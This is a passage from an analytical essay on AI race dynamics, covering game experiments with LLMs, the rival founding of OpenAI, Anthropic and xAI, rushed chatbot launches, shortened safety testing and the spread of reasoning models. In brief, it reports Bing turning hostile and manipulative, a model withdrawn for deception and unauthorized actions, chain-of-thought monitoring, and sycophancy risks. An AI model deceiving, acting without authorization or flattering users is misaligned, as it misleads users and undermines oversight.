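| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | Risk cap for two, rival's last choice for one |

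GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but, unlike people, did not follow its rival's choices. Claude Opus 5 responded to the cap far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the cap was low and almost never when it was high. This is roughly the strategy that earns the most on average. Since both copies played this way, the rival's last choice predicted Claude's next choice only because it revealed the cap.

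People also varied more than Claude Opus 5. When Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people's openings covered all eleven and the model's only two. This difference is less surprising given that sixty runs of one model are more like sixty games by the same person than games by sixty people.

The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. The researchers told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's average rate of Unsafe choices in this game is therefore weak evidence of any settled attitude to risk.

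Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as rivals were added. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the market is worth 4 points however many companies share it, so two Safe companies earn 1 point each per round, while five Safe companies lose 0.2 each.

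In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, as fear of falling behind would predict. When the prompt described a bold executive, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because companies that often choose Unsafe tend to take the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's rate hardly depended on its position.

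We also don't know how well the seven models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those that required it to update the state of the race after a move.

### From a £2 prize to a frontier lab

Participants in the human experiment played for only £2, but larger stakes would not necessarily have made them more careful. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that most studies of economic games find no strong effect of stakes. In its own prisoner's dilemma experiments, people who faced several different stakes cooperated less when the stakes were higher. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* found that contestants on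 the British game show *Golden Balls* were also more likely to betray their partner when the prize was relatively large. So the small prize may not have exaggerated people's willingness to race. Companies may still behave differently, because they have boards, lawyers and months to deliberate.

A bigger problem is that a setback in the experiment ruins only the player who suffers it, much as a faulty product might ruin the company that sold it. When the hazard is shared, a lab can lose everything through a rival's carelessness, and finishing second does not protect it.

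A shared hazard could have made the players more careful or less, depending on how their risks combined. Suppose that, with the 60 per cent cap, a setback to either player wiped out both. A player who was always Safe against an Unsafe rival would earn 2.2 on average instead of 5.4, so there would be less to gain from being careful alone. But two players who were always Unsafe would earn 10.9 each instead of 27.2. With both changes, a player would need to be only 46 per cent confident in its rival before choosing Safe, instead of 68 per cent. Han and colleagues included only the first effect in a version of their model, and found little change in short races and slightly more Unsafe play in long ones.

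Other experiments have tested shared hazards. In a game that Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, six people start with €40 each and have ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common fund. If they fall short, they may all lose the money they kept. Most groups failed, and only about half succeeded even when the chance of loss was 90 per cent, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) repeated the 90 per cent version in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*. Over 65 per cent of their groups succeeded when they knew which round was the last, but fewer did when the end was very uncertain. In the groups that succeeded despite the uncertainty, players tended to give more after others had given more, so copying can support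 restraint as well as undermine it. However, players in this game win nothing for finishing ahead of the others, whereas a lab might.

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, participants play governments and technology companies that are rivals but face a shared danger. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is based on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The companies usually ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. These findings are the impressions of three people who ran the games rather than measurements of players' choices, and the game starts in conditions that already resemble a race.

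## New labs founded out of distrust of existing ones

Three of today's frontier AI labs exist partly because their founders did not trust whoever was ahead. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's distrusted OpenAI. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, also came to distrust it and started xAI, now part of SpaceX. Formal models and experiments leave out this kind of entry because the number of competitors is fixed before anyone moves.

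### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In 2015, Google owned DeepMind, the lab led by Hassabis, and seemed far ahead of everyone else. That May, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", in which case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this email and many of those below, which Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public.

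The founders' main safeguard was making OpenAI a nonprofit, so that no investor could demand a return. Altman also proposed bylaws requiring the lab to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk had doubts about the structure even then, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

The new lab had to compete from its first day. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits, and OpenAI soon raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk told his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. In an assurance game, following that advice leads to racing, even though it may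 be good for business.

By 2017, OpenAI's founders had realized they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Ilya Sutskever, the lab's leading scientist, listed what it had to do to be "in the business of building safe AGI". The first item was to have the best AI results every year, and another was to secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk agreed that the lab should create a for-profit company but demanded control of it. Sutskever and co-founder Greg Brockman then wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but thought Musk's terms would let him become a dictator himself. Musk left the board in February 2018.

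In March 2019, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The need to keep up with Google had led OpenAI to weaken its main safeguard within four years of its founding.

The founders foresaw the danger of a race. Altman's April 2018 draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the lab's principles, included a promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The promise would typically apply once that project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. If every lab kept such a promise, there would be no race in the final stage before AGI. But OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified, and its founders had started it because they thought the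 leading lab did not meet that standard.

### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission, went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On May 18, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

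Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead that it seemed hopeless (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk testified that he asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said he had wanted the opposite of Google, which to him meant an open-source nonprofit (Dawn, 2026, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

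The emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than this testimony, because Musk and Altman wrote them before they were opponents in court. They show that the fear of Google was real but hard to separate from ambition. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and warned in the same message that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped". Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He doubted that love of humanity was driving any of the people involved, and said "It's power."

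### Anthropic and the loss of trust in OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and led its work on the language model GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and then founded Anthropic with six other former OpenAI employees, including his sister Daniela.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said his group had noticed that AI systems kept improving as developers used more data and computing power. The group had measured this on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train and expected it to continue when models cost billions. He said OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed with the forecast, but his group did not feel those leaders were serious about the care that such a powerful technology required.

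Dario Amodei has since said that he left OpenAI because he no longer trusted the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreements, The Decoder reports. In June 2026, he asked why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). Fortune adds that Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products. Daniela Amodei puts it more gently, telling an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that they were "running towards something versus running away from something". These explanations came years afterwards, when OpenAI was the founders' main competitor, so they are weaker evidence than emails from the time would be.

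Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. It therefore avoided an awkward conversion from a nonprofit like OpenAI's, but it also had investors to satisfy from the beginning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why the founders wanted to build the technology themselves rather than set up a safety institute. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices developers make, such as how they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that made these choices well could publish its methods and put pressure on others to match it, which he calls a "race to the top". He says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

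When Altman wrote his 2015 email, he wanted someone other than Google to be first, so his plan depended on winning, whereas Amodei's can work as long as other companies follow Anthropic's example. Amodei does think his plan works better if Anthropic is ahead, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### Musk's pause letter and xAI

In October 2022, Musk texted Altman that he was disturbed by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch", since he had provided much of the early money. In March 2023, he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk started xAI that same month.

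Signing the letter while starting xAI was not necessarily hypocritical. As in an assurance game, a person can want everyone to stop, expect that they won't, and prepare to compete. However, Musk gave up very little by signing. xAI had no model anywhere near GPT-4, so a six-month pause would have held back OpenAI while xAI hired staff and bought chips. His signature is therefore weak evidence of what he would have done if xAI had been ahead.

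xAI's structure also sat badly with his reasons for distrusting OpenAI. Musk testified in 2026 that the people building AGI should be free of any need to make money, and then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). When lawyers asked why he had not made it a charity, he answered that for-profit companies can benefit society. The judge found it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

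Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reported that Musk also admitted xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. xAI therefore caught up partly by learning from the lab its founder distrusted. Even so, it was losing ground by May 2026. Downloads of its chatbot, Grok, had fallen by 60 per cent since January, and more than 50 employees had left for competitors, according to TIME (2026).

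### If someone will build it anyway

The founders' strongest argument is that if powerful AI is coming whatever they do, staying out would spare them blame but would not prevent it, and would leave decisions about testing, security and release to less careful people. OpenAI's founders also wanted to stop any one company or person from controlling AGI.

They achieved part of this second aim, since Google did not end up with a monopoly. In June 2026, the judge in Musk's case doubted his remaining antitrust claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. But the labs now blame this competition for their speed. Spreading power among more labs and giving each lab time to be careful are both reasonable goals, but they conflict.

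The usual objection is that every new lab makes the race worse. A new lab adds a competitor and attracts money that might not otherwise have gone into AI. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. A new lab also shortens the leader's lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win, and Google may have been in that position in 2015. When OpenAI hired Google's researchers, it narrowed the gap by weakening Google and strengthening itself.

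In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its work openly might increase the risk to the world. Two years later, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote that OpenAI could not compete seriously with Google on its current funding. He thought that by continuing to publish, OpenAI "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and use it at a larger scale.

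The argument that AI "will be built anyway" does not answer this objection, because a new lab might still bring AGI forward by several years and leave less time for safety research. The founders need the stronger claim that AI would have arrived about as soon without them. That was harder to defend in 2015, when one company was far ahead, than in 2021 or 2023, when several were already competing. But a later entrant's caution also makes less difference, since it is only one lab among many.

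OpenAI was meant to be the careful alternative, but the founders of the two later labs decided that it wasn't careful enough. Some of its own senior staff reached that view within about five years, and Musk later agreed. OpenAI may still have been more careful than Google. But if its critics were right, a lab's good intentions at its founding are a poor guide to how it behaves once it has competitors and investors. The critics may instead have been wrong, in which case they added competitors for a mistaken reason.

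### When a new lab reduces the risk

A small calculation shows what the founders need. Suppose one lab will build the decisive system, and let

- *r* be the chance of catastrophe if the new lab never exists
- *w* be the chance that the new lab wins
- *c* be the chance of catastrophe if it does
- *h* be the extra risk that its presence adds if another lab wins, because everyone hurries.

With the new lab, the total risk is *wc* + (1 − *w*)(*r* + *h*). This is lower than *r* only when *w*(*r* − *c*) > (1 − *w*)*h*.

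Suppose the risk is 20 per cent if an existing lab wins and 10 per cent if the newcomer wins, and the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning. Before counting any extra hurry it causes, the newcomer lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. Founding it is worthwhile if that hurry raises the other labs' risk by less than 3.3 points. If competition weakens the newcomer's own standards and raises its risk to 15 per cent, the others' risk can rise by only 1.7 points. If the newcomer becomes no more careful than its rivals, founding it is a mistake if it makes them hurry more.

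These numbers are invented, but the structure helps show where the disagreement lies. The founders were right that a new lab could catch up with the leaders. In December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically, and four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT. But *w* and *h* tend to rise together, because a lab with no chance of winning gives its rivals no reason to hurry.

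Under Amodei's theory, *h* can be negative if rivals copy enough of a new lab's precautions, and the lab then reduces risk even if it never wins. The theory matters even more if several labs' systems could each cause a catastrophe, because a careful newcomer then adds a smaller risk of its own instead of replacing a careless rival. To reduce the total risk, it has to lower the risk from other labs by more than it adds.

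Nobody has measured *h*. Amodei has called Anthropic and OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab. Comparing them might show which is more careful, but it can't show how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic. A merger would have undone the split more directly, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports merging teams. The trial confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic met to discuss a merger in 2023, during Altman's brief removal as chief executive, but they remained competitors.

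## ChatGPT, the "code red" responses and shorter safety testing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and more than a million people used it within five days. By the end of March 2023, Microsoft and Google had released chatbots too, although some of their own staff had warned of the dangers. Emails, recordings and memos from those four months that reached the press show unusually clearly how a rival's launch can change a company's plans.

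### Google's change of plan

OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, although it was already testing a better model, GPT-4. People with knowledge of the company later told reporters that its executives had feared a competitor would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and had given staff about two weeks to launch their own. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's likeliest rivals, had a chatbot, Claude, but had decided not to release it. If these anonymous accounts are right, OpenAI started the rush by hurrying to beat a launch that Anthropic had put off.

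Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, which could have rivalled ChatGPT, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that December. Google's own researchers had developed the technology behind both. In 2020 the company had announced a similar system, Meena, but judged it too risky to release, according to three people quoted in a 2023 New York Times investigation that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

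Google had a commercial reason for caution as well as safety concerns. Digital advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. It is hard to say how long Google would have held back if chatbots had been good for its main business.

After ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red", though chief executive Sundar Pichai later said he hadn't used the phrase himself, according to Fortune (2023). The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that the company's whole agenda changed within nine days. Pichai wanted a set of AI products immediately. He turned to Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, who had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed the safety of the company's products.

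Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended Walker's meeting with the council. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, she told her staff that Walker had called AI "the company priority", asked what concerns people had and said "Let's get in line." He wanted AI projects to move through review faster, although some executives said they would maintain safety standards. Grant and Metz reported that Google also reassigned employees, including some from Trust and Safety, to build and release AI products. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google planned to add generative AI to every major service with over a billion users within months.

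### Bing and Bard

Microsoft's plans began before ChatGPT. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and chief executive Satya Nadella tried OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft was the challenger in search, so it had little to lose from a chatbot that disrupted Google's business.

Microsoft's safety work was already under strain before ChatGPT's release. In the spring of 2022, ethicists and other employees warned that the planned chatbot's technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest AI ethics teams to other groups. ChatGPT can't have caused that reorganization, because it was released a month later. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in mid-March 2023. Five current and former employees told The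 New York Times that the company did not consistently enforce its guidelines on responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

In March, after Microsoft had launched its chatbot, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in a much-quoted email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that the gap is sometimes only weeks. Companies are unlikely to state the belief behind a race much more plainly in writing. Because the email came after the launch, it is evidence of the mood at Microsoft rather than of why the company launched when it did.

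Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, and Microsoft unveiled the new Bing the next day. On February 8, Reuters (2023) pointed out that a Google advertisement showed Bard wrongly suggesting that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system (South China Morning Post, *Google's ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value, and its shares were down nearly 9 per cent at one point.

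Reuters blamed the sell-off on both the mistake and a company event that failed to impress, and said that both had fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Investors who sold for that reason were giving Google an incentive to move faster, not just punishing it for carelessness.

Bing failed in a different way, with replies that could become hostile or intimate in long conversations. It described itself as "betrayed and angry" when a user turned out to be a journalist, Prakash (2023) reported. It also declared its love for a New York Times reporter and disparaged his marriage, according to *Bing Unbound*. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. The company admitted that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot as they had (Tech Wire Asia, *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*). Longer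 trials of open-ended conversation would probably have exposed the problem before launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on March 14, after about six months of testing. This delay did not keep the model from the public, because OpenAI's partner, Microsoft, was already running Bing on an early version.

Google had asked employees to try Bard before its public release. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, according to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). An internal message quoted by 9to5Google read, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch."

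In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She confirmed that she had changed the document, but said she had corrected false assumptions and added more risks. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should go ahead. Google released Bard to some users on March 21 and said it had limited the release because of the internal debates.

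In 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that the system had still had many problems (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, Google would have launched a chatbot at some point in 2023 anyway. Competition would then have given Google some months less to fix those problems, but it would not have been the reason Google launched a chatbot at all.

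### OpenAI's own code red

Three years later, in November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's best model on several measures. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He delayed work on advertising and autonomous AI agents. He also told teams to pause the video app Sora and longer-term work towards AGI, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Keegan in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*.

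OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Sources told The Verge that OpenAI had moved up the release from later in December (reported in Sun, 2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. Kahn (2025) notes in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before Altman's memo. Both accounts may be true, since a company can bring forward the launch of a model it has already finished. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, and none of these reports identifies a test that OpenAI dropped.

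OpenAI's executives also played down the phrase. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told Fortune (2025) that many businesses use code reds to sharpen focus. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), research chief Mark Chen said the company had declared one before. About three months later, Simo told staff they were still "very much acting as if it's a code red", according to Futurism's *Code Crimson*.

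The two emergencies affected safety differently. Google took people from Trust and Safety and rushed out a product its reviewers thought unready. OpenAI moved people from agents and AGI research to ChatGPT, which 800 million people already used every week, and so delayed some of the work that most worries safety researchers. The change may have added a smaller risk, because the memo also called for "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* warned that training on users' reactions could make ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with people.

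### How long do labs test?

The best-supported case of a rushed launch with less testing for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. A rushed launch does not necessarily mean less testing of this kind.

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing such risks. Three people told The Washington Post anonymously that leaders had pressed the safety team to finish in time for a fixed launch date, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said.

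A representative of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations had taken place in one week. He said this was enough time to complete them but admitted it had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand, and executives had agreed that if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but would allow more time in future.

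Two former employees criticized OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had left in February, so he was presumably describing earlier releases. Neither man said how long the tests took.

Other testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions from early March to late June, starting about two months before the launch and continuing for weeks after it. OpenAI therefore can't have published the card until more than a month after the public got the model.

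Since then, developers have again published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. A late report prevents outsiders from checking the tests when their objections might matter, though it does not prove that the tests were late or short.

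Citing anonymous sources, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but was giving testers only days for its new o3 model. People involved said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called the change "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

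Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2025. Days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team worried that the model might help people create bioweapons. Staff offered to work through the night and settle the question within 72 hours. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that he replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful", given the competition.

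Amodei told much of this story himself, and it reflects well on him. It still shows that a lab under pressure can delay a launch, at least for a few days while raising billions of dollars. It also shows that people may rush without being ordered to, since the staff here volunteered.

The most useful evidence from 2026 concerns how much time outside evaluators get to test models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found from Anthropic's own reports that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about one week. This is well short of the recommendation, even though Anthropic is known for caution. It does not show that testing time has shrunk, because the comparison does not include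 earlier practice.

The cases are hard to combine into a trend, because each figure measures something different.

| Model | Time | What the time covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Safety testing as a whole | Press report |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks | Confirmed by a company representative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Almost a week | Extra work on one concern | Interview with Amodei |
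| o3 (2025) | Days | Access for some testers | Anonymous sources |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 (2025) | About one week | Access for outside evaluators | Anthropic's reports |

Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that AI has no universal standard for safety testing, as América TeVé's *Anthropic y OpenAI alertan sobre la seguridad de IA* reported in September 2026. Without one, companies have no common way to measure testing time. The evidence supports the claim that some important tests have had very little time, but it is much less certain that testing has fallen from months to days across the industry.

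### What automation can replace

OpenAI's defence is partly convincing. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model far faster than people can. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how labs also test models throughout development rather than only at the end. If a lab has spent months testing earlier versions, a short final check may be enough.

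How well tests of an intermediate version apply to the released model depends on how much the model changes near the end of development. A former OpenAI employee criticized the company for testing intermediate versions, and OpenAI answered that they were almost identical to the final ones. Longer testing doesn't remove this difficulty. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that outsiders assess a version the lab never releases.

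Automation helps least when evaluators don't yet know what to look for. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that tests using a single prompt may miss behaviour that appears only as a conversation develops, and a similar problem had already appeared with Bing in 2023.

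The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had skipped some safety testing. Testers can give a model extra training on a harmful subject to find out how dangerous it could become if misused. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Running other tests faster does not make up for this omission. OpenAI said that there was no agreed requirement to do such training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods.

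Quick testing can still stop a release. In October 2026, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, because internal tests found more deception and more unauthorized actions. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman called this a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. But these were faults customers would have noticed, unlike most catastrophic risks.

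### Fear or ordinary rivalry?

The managers in these episodes mostly feared losing business to their rivals. One Google executive called the response to ChatGPT make or break for the company's future. In 2025, OpenAI was spending heavily and counting on raising another $100 billion. Nothing in the leaked material suggests that Google hurried because it thought OpenAI's chatbot was dangerous, or that OpenAI later hurried because it thought Gemini was. The belief that a careful lab must stay ahead of careless ones doesn't explain these launches, though it may matter in decisions about what to build.

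Google may also have learned from ChatGPT's success that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made things up. Nobody knew this before November 2022, when OpenAI, which had less of a reputation to lose, released ChatGPT. If so, Google's launch was a reasonable response to new evidence, similar to that of a firm in Choi and colleagues' model that waits to learn from a rival's release.

But Google's own testers had found Bard's advice on landing a plane unsafe, and ChatGPT's popularity was no evidence against that finding. Learning from ChatGPT's success can explain why Google became willing to release a chatbot at all, but commercial rivalry better explains why it rushed to announce Bard the day before Microsoft's event and released it six weeks later against its reviewers' advice.

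## Open publication and the spread of reasoning models

Google could respond to ChatGPT within months because its own researchers had developed the underlying technology. A company without that knowledge has to acquire it, and AI developers learn much of what they know from one another. The faster they learn, the sooner a leader loses its advantage.

The spread of reasoning models is easy to follow because one lab introduced the technique without explaining it and another published a similar one four months later. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers improve this working through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes successful attempts more likely.

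### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. The company disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's scores rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. It did not publish the algorithm or the training data.

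OpenAI also hid the chains of thought and showed users only a summary. One reason was safety. OpenAI hoped to monitor the chains for signs of manipulation. This would work only if it did not train the model to make them look acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. But it also cited "competitive advantage". Rivals could have used the chains as training examples.

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Anyone could download the model's weights, and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explained the method. DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem:

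1. The model writes 16 attempts.
2. The program rewards an attempt for a correct answer and for following the required format.
3. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If all 16 follow the format, each correct attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes less compute than the usual one because it doesn't need a second model to estimate how well an attempt should do.

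DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning at this stage. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. Its output also mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek used readable examples and further training to produce R1.

| Test | o1 (December 2024 version) | R1 |
|---|---|---|
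| AIME mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 2061 | 2029 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, where programs can check answers, but answered fewer factual questions correctly. It came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, but until early December OpenAI had offered customers only a weaker preview. The updated safety report for o1 is dated December 5 (OpenAI, 2024), 46 days before R1's release.

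DeepSeek's reasoning training cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. This covers less than 12 days of training on 512 Nvidia chips, plus the creation of training data. It excludes preparatory experiments on other chips and the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek had spent on the underlying model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Adding reasoning thus cost about a twentieth as much as building the underlying model. A company that already had a good language model could afford to copy the technique once it knew how.

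### Copies and responses

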